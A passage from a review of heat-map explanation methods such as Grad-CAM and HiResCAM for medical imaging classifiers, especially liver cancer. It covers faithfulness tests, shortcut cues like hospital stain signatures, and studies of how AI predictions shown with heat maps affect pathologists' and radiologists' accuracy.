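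Score-CAM doesn't use gradients, but it did little better because it also gives each feature map a single weight. That weight applies to the whole map, so it can't show that the network uses only the top of it.

HiResCAM scored zero because a cell with no connection to the model's output has a gradient of zero. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the output. Pixels in the band between could affect it through the filters of the cells above, but HiResCAM could never mark them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. HiResCAM avoided the ignored region here but could miss regions that mattered, so a blank area on its map doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the scan.

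### Which liver networks are exposed

Global average pooling makes the averaging harmless, as long as the map comes from the layer just before the pooling.

| How the network ends, and where the map comes from | Can averaging misplace heat? | Liver example |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling, then one linear layer; map from the last convolutional layer | No | ResNet-50 used by Faisal and colleagues |
| Pooling, then several linear layers; map from the last convolutional layer | No, but the cells need not add up to the score | VGG11 adapted by Zhang and colleagues |
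| Linear layers attached directly to the grid | Yes | Standard VGG16, the design Savaş used |
| Any ending; map from an earlier layer | Yes | Swin Transformer used by Mali and colleagues |

This makes two of the suspicious findings in the last section look weaker. Savaş found heat in the corners of MRI slices and interpreted it as a sign of uncertainty. If the network kept VGG16's standard final layers, some of that heat may be in areas the network did not use. The same may be true of the heat outside the liver in one of the maps Mali and colleagues published, because their transformer processes the patches further after the mapped layer, so the gradients can differ from patch to patch.

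Pinnock and colleagues reported heat on the mediastinum, which is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The standard MobileNetV2 uses pooling, so averaging would not have moved the heat if they mapped the last layer, though the coarse grid remains a problem.

Researchers can check for this fault with almost no extra computation, because HiResCAM needs only the feature maps and gradients that Grad-CAM has already computed. If the two maps agree, averaging the gradients has not distorted the Grad-CAM map, but if they differ, a study should at least print both.

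### Does the map change when the network does?

A heat map that explains a network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a network trained on photographs with random numbers, working back from the output through 17 blocks. After each step, they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals.

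Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of small pictures of digits and clothing, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. They give the example of assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. A network trained this way has learned nothing about what makes a picture a 3 or a shoe. If its maps look the same as those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show what the properly trained network learned.

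Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation works back to individual pixels and drops negative gradients on the way. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map to get a sharper picture. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained network. The crisp detail that makes Guided Grad-CAM attractive for outlining a lesion is therefore poor evidence of what a classifier learned.

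Grad-CAM passed the tests, but on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. A person comparing them by eye could miss the difference. A method can also pass these tests while highlighting places the model did not use. In the example with the lesion and the spleen, Grad-CAM depends on the weights, but only through their average, and it puts half the heat in the wrong place.

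### Checks on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied a wider set of checks to eight methods, using one collection of 10,675 chest X-rays for collapsed lungs and another of 14,863 for pneumonia. They tested whether the highlighted area matched the marked abnormality, whether the map changed when they randomised the weights, and whether two separately trained networks gave similar maps, first with the same design and then with different designs. Every method failed at least one check.

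To measure localisation, they treated each pixel's heat as a guess that the pixel belonged to the abnormality, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. As a baseline, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into one picture. That picture is the same for every patient, so it can't reflect what a network did with any particular X-ray.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
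|---|---|---|
| Range of the eight methods | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| One fixed average picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the fixed picture for collapsed lungs and did worse for pneumonia. Heat in roughly the right place can therefore reflect little more than where an abnormality usually lies. This should concern liver researchers too, because the liver is in much the same place in most abdominal scans.

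XRAI, the best method at localisation, failed the randomisation check on both collections. Grad-CAM passed on both, and so did Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in Adebayo and colleagues' test. Arun and colleagues passed a method if its map from the random network resembled the original less than two different patients' maps usually resemble each other. Whether a method passes evidently depends on how researchers measure the change.

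When maps from different networks were compared, Grad-CAM fell short of the chosen similarity threshold for collapsed lungs but met it for pneumonia, both when the networks shared a design and when they did not. Low similarity may not count against the maps, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different cues, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations need not agree.

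### Heat maps against radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others marked the same findings independently to show how well experts agree. The researchers measured intersection over union (IoU) and the hit rate, which is the share of images in which the heat map's hottest point, or the point a radiologist chose, lies inside the reference outline.

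Grad-CAM with a DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was 24.0% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregularly shaped. It is likely to have the same difficulty with small liver lesions.

The network detected support devices, which include chest drains, pacemakers and feeding tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point lay on a device in only 35.5% of cases. DenseNets pool before their single linear layer, so averaging should not be the cause. The grid may be too coarse for thin tubes, or the network may recognise patients with devices partly by other signs. Either way, a map that misses a tube is weak evidence that the network didn't detect it. The same would apply when checking whether a liver model uses a bile duct stent as a shortcut.

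Saporta and colleagues also found that IoU rose weakly with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across the ten findings. This seems to support the link Mali and colleagues drew between low confidence and scattered heat, but part of the correlation follows from the method, because Saporta's team blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a cut-off. The hit rate, which they measured without blanking any maps, rose with confidence for four of the ten findings.

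### A wrong map or a wrong model

When a heat map overlaps poorly with a lesion, the poor overlap doesn't show what went wrong. The map may be accurate and the network may be using the wrong place, the network may be using the lesion while the map highlights somewhere else, or both may be wrong. Saporta and colleagues think the worst outcome is that developers reject a sound network because of a bad map.

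Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should never judge an explanation method by how well its heat map overlaps an object, because nobody knows in advance that the network used the object. Once the map has been proven faithful, however, overlap can help researchers judge the network. A liver team could follow this advice by choosing a network with pooling and one linear layer, mapping its last convolutional layer, and measuring how much heat falls inside the lesion outlines. Heat outside the outlines would then reflect the network's calculation, within the limits of the coarse grid.

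Researchers have since measured overlap on CT and tissue slides and found very different results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM and radiologists' outlines on 912 lung CT images, and a hit rate of 0.91. These are good localisation figures, but they don't show whether the network needed the highlighted tissue.

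*Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of only 0.08 between its heat maps and experts' outlines. The paper still calls the match between its example maps and known signs of cancer "compelling evidence" that the model learned real disease patterns. An IoU of 0.08 could come from a large patch of heat that completely covers a small lesion, or from heat that mostly misses the lesion. The low score doesn't prove that the network relied on artefacts, but it doesn't help rule them out.

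Tests that alter the image come closer to measuring faithfulness. Researchers typically remove the hottest regions first and record how fast the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* warns that the result depends on the size of the removed pieces, on what replaces them, and on whether researchers track confidence in the predicted diagnosis or the correct one. Filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the result.

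*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) recommends reporting such tests separately from overlap. It examines tumour MRI and a training method that constrains the heat maps. Its dataset has a known bias that lets a network classify the tumours from information outside them, so the paper does not treat high accuracy, or a closer match between the heat and the tumour's outline, as evidence that the network used the tumour.

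## When the heat map looks right but the model uses a shortcut

Even a faithful heat map shows only the location of what the model used. Heat on a liver tumour is therefore evidence against some shortcuts, such as a drain at the edge of the scan, but not against a cue that lies on the tumour itself or covers the whole image.

### Two networks with the same heat map

Suppose two hypothetical networks score CT scans for HCC. Each has a single filter in its last layer, followed by global average pooling and a weight of 2. The filter in the first, the texture network, responds to tumour texture, while the filter in the second, the grain network, responds to the fine grain that one hospital's scanner leaves in its images. The grain predicts the label because that hospital treats most of the HCC patients in the training data.

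Grain is easiest to detect where tissue is smooth, and in this scan the smoothest area happens to be the tumour, at the top left. Both filters therefore produce the same feature map:

$$A^{\text{texture}} = A^{\text{grain}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The mean is 1, so both networks give a score of 2. The gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 in every cell, and Grad-CAM gives both networks the same map:

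$$L = 0.5 \times \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

A radiologist who approved of one map would have to approve of the other.

HiResCAM doesn't help detect these shortcuts, although it avoids the faults of gradient averaging. Like Grad-CAM, it uses only the feature maps and gradients at the chosen layer. If two networks have the same feature maps and gradients there for a given scan, they produce the same heat map, even if their earlier layers differ. What a filter responds to depends on those earlier layers, which neither formula includes.

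If another hospital scans the same patient on its own scanner, the texture network still gives a score of 2, but the grain network gives 0.

Several shortcut cues in liver data would put heat on the tumour, because embolisation oil and ablation cavities lie inside it and lesion size is a property of the tumour. A network that only measured lesion size could therefore produce heat maps that radiologists would accept.

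### Cues that cover the whole image

Some cues have no particular location. Stain colour affects a whole slide, and contrast timing affects every organ with a blood supply. The reconstruction kernel, a CT setting that determines how sharp and grainy the image is, affects every pixel.

Suppose a network has a lesion filter with a weight of 0.5 and a second filter, with a weight of 1.5, that responds equally everywhere to a sharp kernel:

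$$A^{\text{lesion}} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^{\text{kernel}} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The means are 1 and 2, so the score is 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5. The kernel accounts for 3 of the 3.5, or 86%. The Grad-CAM map before rescaling is

$$L = \begin{bmatrix} 1.25 & 0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0.75 \end{bmatrix}$$

The map is faithful, since its cells add up to 3.5, yet it peaks on the lesion. Dividing by the highest value turns the lesion into 1 and everything else into 0.6, which looks like a red lesion on an evenly tinted background. Some software subtracts the lowest value before dividing, and the result is then

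$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

This is exactly the map of a network that used only the lesion.

Real cues are rarely this even, and the unevenness can make the map more convincing. A sharp kernel accentuates edges, so a filter that detects the kernel may respond most strongly at the rim of a lesion. On a slide, haematoxylin colours cell nuclei purple. A network that measured only the shade of purple would respond most where nuclei are crowded together, as they are in many tumours. A pathologist could easily conclude from the heat map that the network had recognised cancer cells.

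### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Researchers have documented diffuse cues most thoroughly in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slides that supplies much of the training data for liver pathology. The slides came from many hospitals, which preserved, stained and scanned the tissue differently.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (2021), Howard, Dolezal and colleagues trained networks to identify the hospital a slide came from, using slides from over 3,000 patients with six types of tumour. The average AUC for telling one hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so most of the information about the hospital was in the images. Standard methods of correcting stain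 colour lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.850 for every tumour type.

They also created an artificial signature. They picked 23 of 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital and raised the hue, saturation and brightness by up to 5%. When all 23 were altered, a network could identify them with an AUC of 1.00. The most effective colour correction reduced the AUC only to 0.934.

A network that can identify the hospital may not use that ability for a medical task. To test this, Howard and colleagues predicted 58 characteristics of the patients and tumours using two ways of splitting the slides. The first split allowed slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, while the second kept each hospital's slides in a single set. With the second split, the AUC was 0.069 lower on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they could predict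 with the first. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, the AUC dropped from 0.798 to 0.507.

Under the stricter split, performance mostly held for characteristics that pathologists can see in the tissue, such as tumour grade, but dropped for survival and some mutations. This fits a shortcut, since a network is more likely to rely on the hospital's signature when the tissue contains little information about what it is predicting. But Howard and colleagues point out that the stricter split can also discard a real biological association if it occurs at only one hospital, which may explain some of the drop.

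Heat maps would have been of little use here. Howard and colleagues took tiles only from areas that a pathologist had outlined as tumour, so a heat map would have highlighted tumour tissue even if the network had used only the stain.

### What is known about liver slides

The six tumour types did not include liver cancer. Later work has often used the same tumours. For example, *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* uses TCGA's squamous lung cancers, partly because earlier studies of the problem did.

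Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, covered more of the atlas, with 8,579 slides from 141 institutions. They used the internal features of KimiaNet to predict which institution each slide came from. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained this network to identify the type of cancer on TCGA slides. Among the 24 institutions with the most slides, the predictions were right 86% of the time. With features from a network of the same design trained only on everyday photographs, the accuracy was 70%.

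Hospitals contributed different cancers, so KimiaNet's features might have indicated the hospital only because they indicated the cancer type. The researchers therefore repeated the test within each of 30 cancer types. KimiaNet's features did better than the photograph network's in every type, by an average of 14 percentage points. Liver cancer was very probably one of the 30, but the article charts only the five types with the most slides, which don't include liver cancer, and puts the rest in a supplement.

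Dehkharghanian and colleagues conclude that KimiaNet used the hospital signatures to classify cancers. This is plausible, but their test shows only that its features contained this information. The photograph network's features also contained much of it, even though that network had never been trained on slides. The researchers also amplified faint noise in the empty background of some slides and argue that it probably covers the tissue too. A heat map could not single out a cue spread across both.

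A liver study shows how easily a hospital signature can line up with a diagnosis. Jang, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for the Pathologic Diagnosis of Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained a network to separate HCC from cholangiocarcinoma and colorectal metastases. All 366 HCC slides came from TCGA. Of the 374 other slides, 335 came from one Korean hospital and only 39 from TCGA. A network that recognised the source and nothing else would achieve

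$$\text{AUC} = \frac{335}{374} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{39}{374} \approx 0.95$$

The network's actual AUC was 0.998, which is too high for the difference between the two sources to be the whole explanation. Even if it ranked every Korean slide correctly, it must have separated the 39 TCGA slides from the HCC slides with an AUC of about 0.98. (Different hospitals within TCGA may have supplied the two cancers, so signatures could have helped there as well.)

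Jang and colleagues then tested the network on 31 HCC and 29 cholangiocarcinoma slides from a second Korean hospital, and the AUC dropped to 0.745. Adding some of that hospital's slides to the training data raised it to 1.000. They attribute the drop mainly to differences in the tissue slides, such as staining and scanning, and mention ethnic differences as another possible cause. A shortcut would also explain the drop. If the network had learned to treat Korean staining as a sign of "not HCC", that cue would not have helped it tell the two cancers apart when all 60 slides came from the same hospital. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

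A heat map would not reveal a shortcut either. Jang and colleagues trained the network only on tiles that an earlier classifier had rated more than 90% likely to be tumour.

Random splits make such problems harder to notice. *Multi-platform integration of histopathological images and omics data predicts molecular features* describes a study that divided TCGA's liver cancer patients at random into equal training and test sets to predict mutations and other molecular features. Slides from the same hospital can end up in both sets. When Howard and colleagues kept each hospital's slides out of one set or the other, models could no longer predict some characteristics, including some mutations.

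### Planting a shortcut on purpose

With ordinary medical data, nobody knows for certain which cue a network used, so some researchers have added a cue themselves and checked whether the explanations reveal it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class that had the cue in training, they counted the network as relying on it. In their comparison networks, less than 10% of the predictions switched.

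They tested four methods that assign importance to individual pixels, but did not test Grad-CAM. If a network relies on the tag, the ideal map highlights only the tag. The table gives the range of structural similarity index values across the four methods, where 1 means that two maps are identical.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
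| Network that ignores the tag, on tagged images, against the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| The two networks against each other, on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they also marked it when the network did not use it. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps were closer to the ideal map for the network that did not use the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71).

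The last row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave such a person no warning. That may be slightly too strong, because three of the four methods scored 0.42 or lower, about what the paper calls weak similarity, so the two networks' maps did differ. But a hospital usually has no clean network to compare with its own, and a difference between the maps wouldn't show that a tag caused it.

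With the blurred background, none of the four methods reliably indicated the cue, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a network that classifies dog breeds. About half of these people had trained a machine learning model. For networks that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 among people who saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Telling people in advance about possible spurious cues didn't change either median. The heat maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the networks.

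Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible cues and saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV can only test for a cue that someone has already thought of.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that explanations often contain substantial information about a network's reliance on planted cues, but that people often can't perceive it. Better tools might make this information visible, but a radiologist looking at a heat map may still miss it.

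### Planted cues on chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included Grad-CAM in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and added a cue to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the diseased training images. The cue was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, a set of bright vertical lines or a slanted shape that hid part of the lower image. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so the AUC rose as the cue became more common, and the most compromised networks had the highest AUCs, which almost reached 1.

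The researchers scored each explanation by the share of the cue's pixels that fell in the hottest 10% of the map. They counted only images where removing the cue changed the predicted diagnosis, so they could be certain that the network depended on it. Gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, performed poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network relied on the cue.

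SHAP was the best of the methods that can be applied to an existing network. It covers different blocks of the image and credits each block with its effect on the output. It detected the tag extremely well, which Sun and colleagues suggest is because the tag is small enough for one block to cover completely, but it had trouble with the vertical lines. Attri-Net, a network that explains its predictions as part of making them, had the best balance over the three cues.

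In a follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), the explanation shows the pattern the model uses as well as its position. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of enlarged hearts. Attri-Net builds a typical picture for each diagnosis, and the text was legible in the picture for enlarged hearts, so someone who had never thought of a tag could have noticed it. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for oedema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not added it to that class. They suggest this is because the two conditions tend to occur together.

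Writing on an image is easy to spot in a heat map, but a change in stain or contrast timing has no shape to recognise.

### Heat that follows visibility

A heat map may also highlight a planted cue for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, using a translucent watermark as the cue. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the label. In another, half of each had it, so it was useless for prediction. A third version had no watermarks.

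The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images in which the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If heat maps reflect what a network has learned, these networks' maps should have shown far more heat on the watermark than the other networks' maps.

The heat maps barely distinguished networks trained with an informative watermark from those trained with a useless one. With all five methods tested, the watermark area received roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was visible and about the average when it was absent, regardless of the training data. Visibility explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heat maps highlighted the watermark most for networks trained without any watermarks.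 A simple edge detector also gave similar pictures.

A second experiment used a diffuse cue, the lightness of the whole image. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal photographs in the training data and lightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these images relied heavily on lightness, and their AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer correlated with the label. Yet with four of the five methods, the importance assigned to lightness depended on how bright the test image was and hardly at all on the training data. Deconvolution, an older method, was the exception, reacting to altered lightness only in networks that had learned to use it.

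These results weaken the case for some of the apparent successes of heat maps. In a well-known example, a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that a network had supposedly used to recognise horses. The map alone doesn't establish this, because the method might have highlighted the watermark anyway. Similarly, an HCC that appears bright in the arterial phase is one of the most visible things in the scan, so some methods may highlight it whatever the network has learned.

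### A marker that Grad-CAM found

Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, and there is some evidence that it does better. Birchfield's two cat-and-car networks received pictures with the same bright square in the corner, but only one network had learned to use it as a shortcut. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the square in every picture for that network and in none for the other, so the square's visibility alone did not draw the hottest point to it.

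A plain gradient map also scored 0% for the network without the shortcut, so the contrast with Clark's results may come more from how each study measured heat than from Grad-CAM. Birchfield recorded only the hottest point, whereas Clark and colleagues averaged the heat over the whole watermark. An area can receive twice the average heat without containing the peak.

On pictures without the square, Grad-CAM's peak for the shortcut network was still in the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient map. The corner region covers 25 of the picture's 1,024 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would land there about 2% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeds here as a warning about the network, because someone looking through a hundred of these maps would have good reason to investigate the corner.

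The heat map is more doubtful as an explanation of a single prediction, because a square that is absent from the image can't have raised the score, and rescaling gives even a very weak map a peak. To find out whether the corner mattered, someone would have to change its pixels and see whether the score changed.

A heat map's warning also helps only if the viewer recognises it. Savaş, for example, found heat in the corners of liver MRI scans and interpreted it as a sign that the network was uncertain about moderate cirrhosis.

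Heat maps that highlight the wrong area have also accompanied poor performance in real data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, trained one network on chest X-rays labeled only yes or no for each disease, and another on X-rays with boxes drawn around the lesions. The yes-or-no network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.93 on X-rays from the original collection, but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. The network trained with boxes reached 0.67 and 0.78 on those two.

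The Grad-CAM maps of the yes-or-no network often missed the disease. Their localisation score for collapsed lungs was 0.13, against 0.87 for the other network. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Luo and colleagues had to convert Grad-CAM's patches into boxes, while the other network had learned to draw boxes. They also didn't identify the cue the yes-or-no network was using. Still, the heat maps would have been a reasonable warning before anyone tested the network elsewhere.

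### Why the results differ

Birchfield's square was about as easy to catch as a shortcut can be, because it was small, bright and always in the same place, with nothing relevant to the task there. Birchfield also knew where to look. The closest equivalent on a liver scan is a drain or a bile duct stent, if the heat map's cells are small enough to separate it from the lesion.

However, heat maps can miss even a visible, local cue. The gradient-based methods did poorly on the chest X-rays even with a hospital tag. The studies' networks and measures differed too much to say exactly why. Birchfield's network was small and had little to learn from besides the square, which was on every car. Sun and colleagues used a much larger network, and in most of their experiments only some of the diseased images had the cue. They also required the heat to cover the cue, which is harder than placing a single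 point on it.

Whether a heat map helps to find a shortcut also depends on whether the viewer already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a visible cue to make maps of images that contain it, for the class it is supposed to favour. These maps can support the suspicion, but they also marked tags that a network ignored, so the viewer needs a network known not to use the cue for comparison. A viewer who doesn't suspect the cue has no reason to choose the right images.

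Nearly every method failed to reveal diffuse cues, even cues the researchers had planted themselves. This is the more worrying result for liver networks, because differences in scanner, stain and contrast timing are diffuse and hard to avoid when hospitals pool their data. Heat maps with no suspicious hot spots are therefore very weak evidence that a network is free of shortcuts.

### What evidence of reasoning would require

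Papers often present heat on a tumour as a sign that the network reasons as a radiologist would. To support that, a study would first have to name the pattern the network is supposed to recognise. Saying that the network looks at the tumour is too vague, because the texture network and the grain network both do. The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false, such as that the network recognises HCC because the lesion brightens early and then fades.

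The study would then have to show that the score depends on that pattern. If the lesion no longer faded and nothing else in the scan changed, the score for HCC should drop. If the grain changed and the fading stayed, the score should hardly change. Researchers can make such changes by editing images, as a later section explains. The result should also hold for patients in whom the usual cues are misleading, such as those with a small HCC or with HCC in a liver without cirrhosis.

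The size of the effect also matters. A network may respond to fading but still get most of its score from the size of the lesion. It would pass a test of whether fading had any effect, but still miss small tumours.

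## How heat maps change the decisions of pathologists and radiologists

Developers usually justify heat maps by saying that doctors who see which parts of an image influenced a network's output will accept its good advice and reject the bad. Testing this claim requires experiments with doctors. In the main liver experiment, Kiani and colleagues gave their assistant to 11 pathologists at Stanford.

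### The Stanford pathology assistant

Each pathologist diagnosed 80 slides twice, 40 of HCC and 40 of cholangiocarcinoma, in sessions at least two weeks apart. They had the assistant for half of the slides in the first session and for the other half in the second. For each assisted slide, the pathologist picked an area of tumour about half a millimetre wide and uploaded an image of it. The assistant returned a probability and a class activation map for each diagnosis.

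| Pathologists | Correct without the assistant | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Three liver and gut specialists | 227 of 240 (94.6%) | 231 of 240 (96.3%) |
| Three specialists in other fields | 202 of 240 (84.2%) | 209 of 240 (87.1%) |
| Three trainees | 206 of 240 (85.8%) | 215 of 240 (89.6%) |
| Two others, one year into independent practice | 155 of 160 (96.9%) | 149 of 160 (93.1%) |
| All 11 | 790 of 880 (89.8%) | 804 of 880 (91.4%) |

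The 14 extra correct diagnoses were not a statistically significant gain (p = 0.184). Kiani and colleagues did find a significant gain (p = 0.045) among the nine pathologists whose experience fell into clear categories. But they excluded the other two pathologists, who were the only group that did worse with the assistant, so this result is weak evidence of a benefit.

The small average change combines two large effects in opposite directions. On its own, the network was right 84.2% of the time, less often than the unaided pathologists. The assistant multiplied a pathologist's odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the network was right, and cut them to about a quarter (a factor of 0.253) when it was wrong. Both effects held at every level of experience and for both easy and hard tumours.

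Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A pathologist who is right 90% of the time has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Multiplying by 4.289 gives 38.6, which is an accuracy of 97.5%. Multiplying by 0.253 gives 2.28, an accuracy of 69.5%. This pathologist gains 7.5 points when the network is right and loses 20.5 when it is wrong. If the network is right in a share $q$ of cases, the two cancel out when

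$$7.5\,q = 20.5\,(1-q), \qquad q \approx 0.73$$

A network that is right less than 73% of the time would make this pathologist less accurate. This figure is rough because it assumes that the slides the network gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest.

The pathologists seemed to rely on the assistant most when the tumour was hard to classify. On poorly differentiated tumours, which have lost most of the features of their original tissue, they were right 76% of the time unaided. With the assistant, they were right 94.7% of the time when the network was right and 31.0% when it was wrong. On the easier tumours, they were right 91.7% of the time unaided, 98.2% with the assistant when the network was right, and 65.4% when it was wrong. The drop from 76% to 31% probably overstates the harm, since the first figure covers all the hard slides and the second only those the network got wrong.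 The odds ratio of 0.253 doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same slides with and without the assistant.

### Was it the map or the prediction?

Kiani and colleagues always showed the probabilities and the maps together. Their experiment compares diagnoses made with both to diagnoses made with neither, so it can't show what the maps contributed.

In terms of odds, the measured effect of a wrong answer is a product:

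$$0.253 = \text{effect of the prediction} \times \text{further effect of the map}$$

If the wrong prediction alone would have multiplied the odds by 0.15, the map's factor would be about 1.7, and the map would have helped pathologists resist the error. If the prediction alone would have multiplied the odds by 0.5, the map's factor would be about 0.5, and the map would have made the error more persuasive. The result is equally consistent with a factor of 1, as would be expected if pathologists ignored the maps. Distinguishing between these possibilities would have required a third condition in which pathologists saw only the probabilities.

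This study used a DenseNet with class activation maps, so averaging gradients could not have misplaced the heat on its maps. The pathologists had chosen the tissue themselves, so they would have seen heat on tumour whether the network's answer was right or wrong.

A wrong AI prediction can greatly reduce radiologists' accuracy even without a heat map. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category (the standard grading for breast images), which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced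 radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The experiment's error rate of 30% was high, and the readers had been primed to trust the system, so the figures don't apply directly to hospitals. But they make it plausible that the probabilities caused most of the harm at Stanford.

### The gadoxetic-acid MRI study

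A newer liver study reports a clearer gain for radiologists. Morton, in *Explainable DL MRI model shows promise diagnosing liver cancer*, describes work by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) on MRI with gadoxetic acid, a contrast agent that working liver cells take up. They used scans of 839 patients from five Chinese hospitals, which showed 1,023 lesions, 594 of them HCC. One part of their model separates HCC from other lesions, and another labels the LI-RADS features it detects.

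Two radiologists read scans with and without the model. With the model, sensitivity (the share of HCCs correctly identified) rose from 72% to 86% for the first radiologist and from 74% to 89% for the second. Their specificity (the share of other lesions correctly ruled out) stayed at 93% and 95%. Both also identified more of the major LI-RADS features.

The readers saw the diagnosis, its estimated probability and boxes around the lesions. People had drawn the boxes by hand, and the network received them as part of its input, so a box marks the lesion to be judged, not the evidence the network used. The readers' gain isn't evidence for the study's explainable approach, because an accurate model's probability alone might have produced it. An editorial that Morton quotes nonetheless praises the approach as a possible template for other areas of radiology.

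On a test set of 119 HCCs and 75 other lesions, this model had a sensitivity of 91.6% and a specificity of 90.7%. It detected HCC better than either radiologist did unaided, whereas the Stanford network did worse than the pathologists. The model made only about 17 errors on the whole set, and with so few errors a study can easily show a good average result but reveal little about how radiologists respond when the model is wrong.

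### Experiments that isolate the explanation

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made the comparison missing from liver research, in a different area of medicine, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions either alone or with image-based explanations. The participants used chest X-rays, symptoms and test results to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. Some predictions came from models deliberately built with a systematic bias.

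| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
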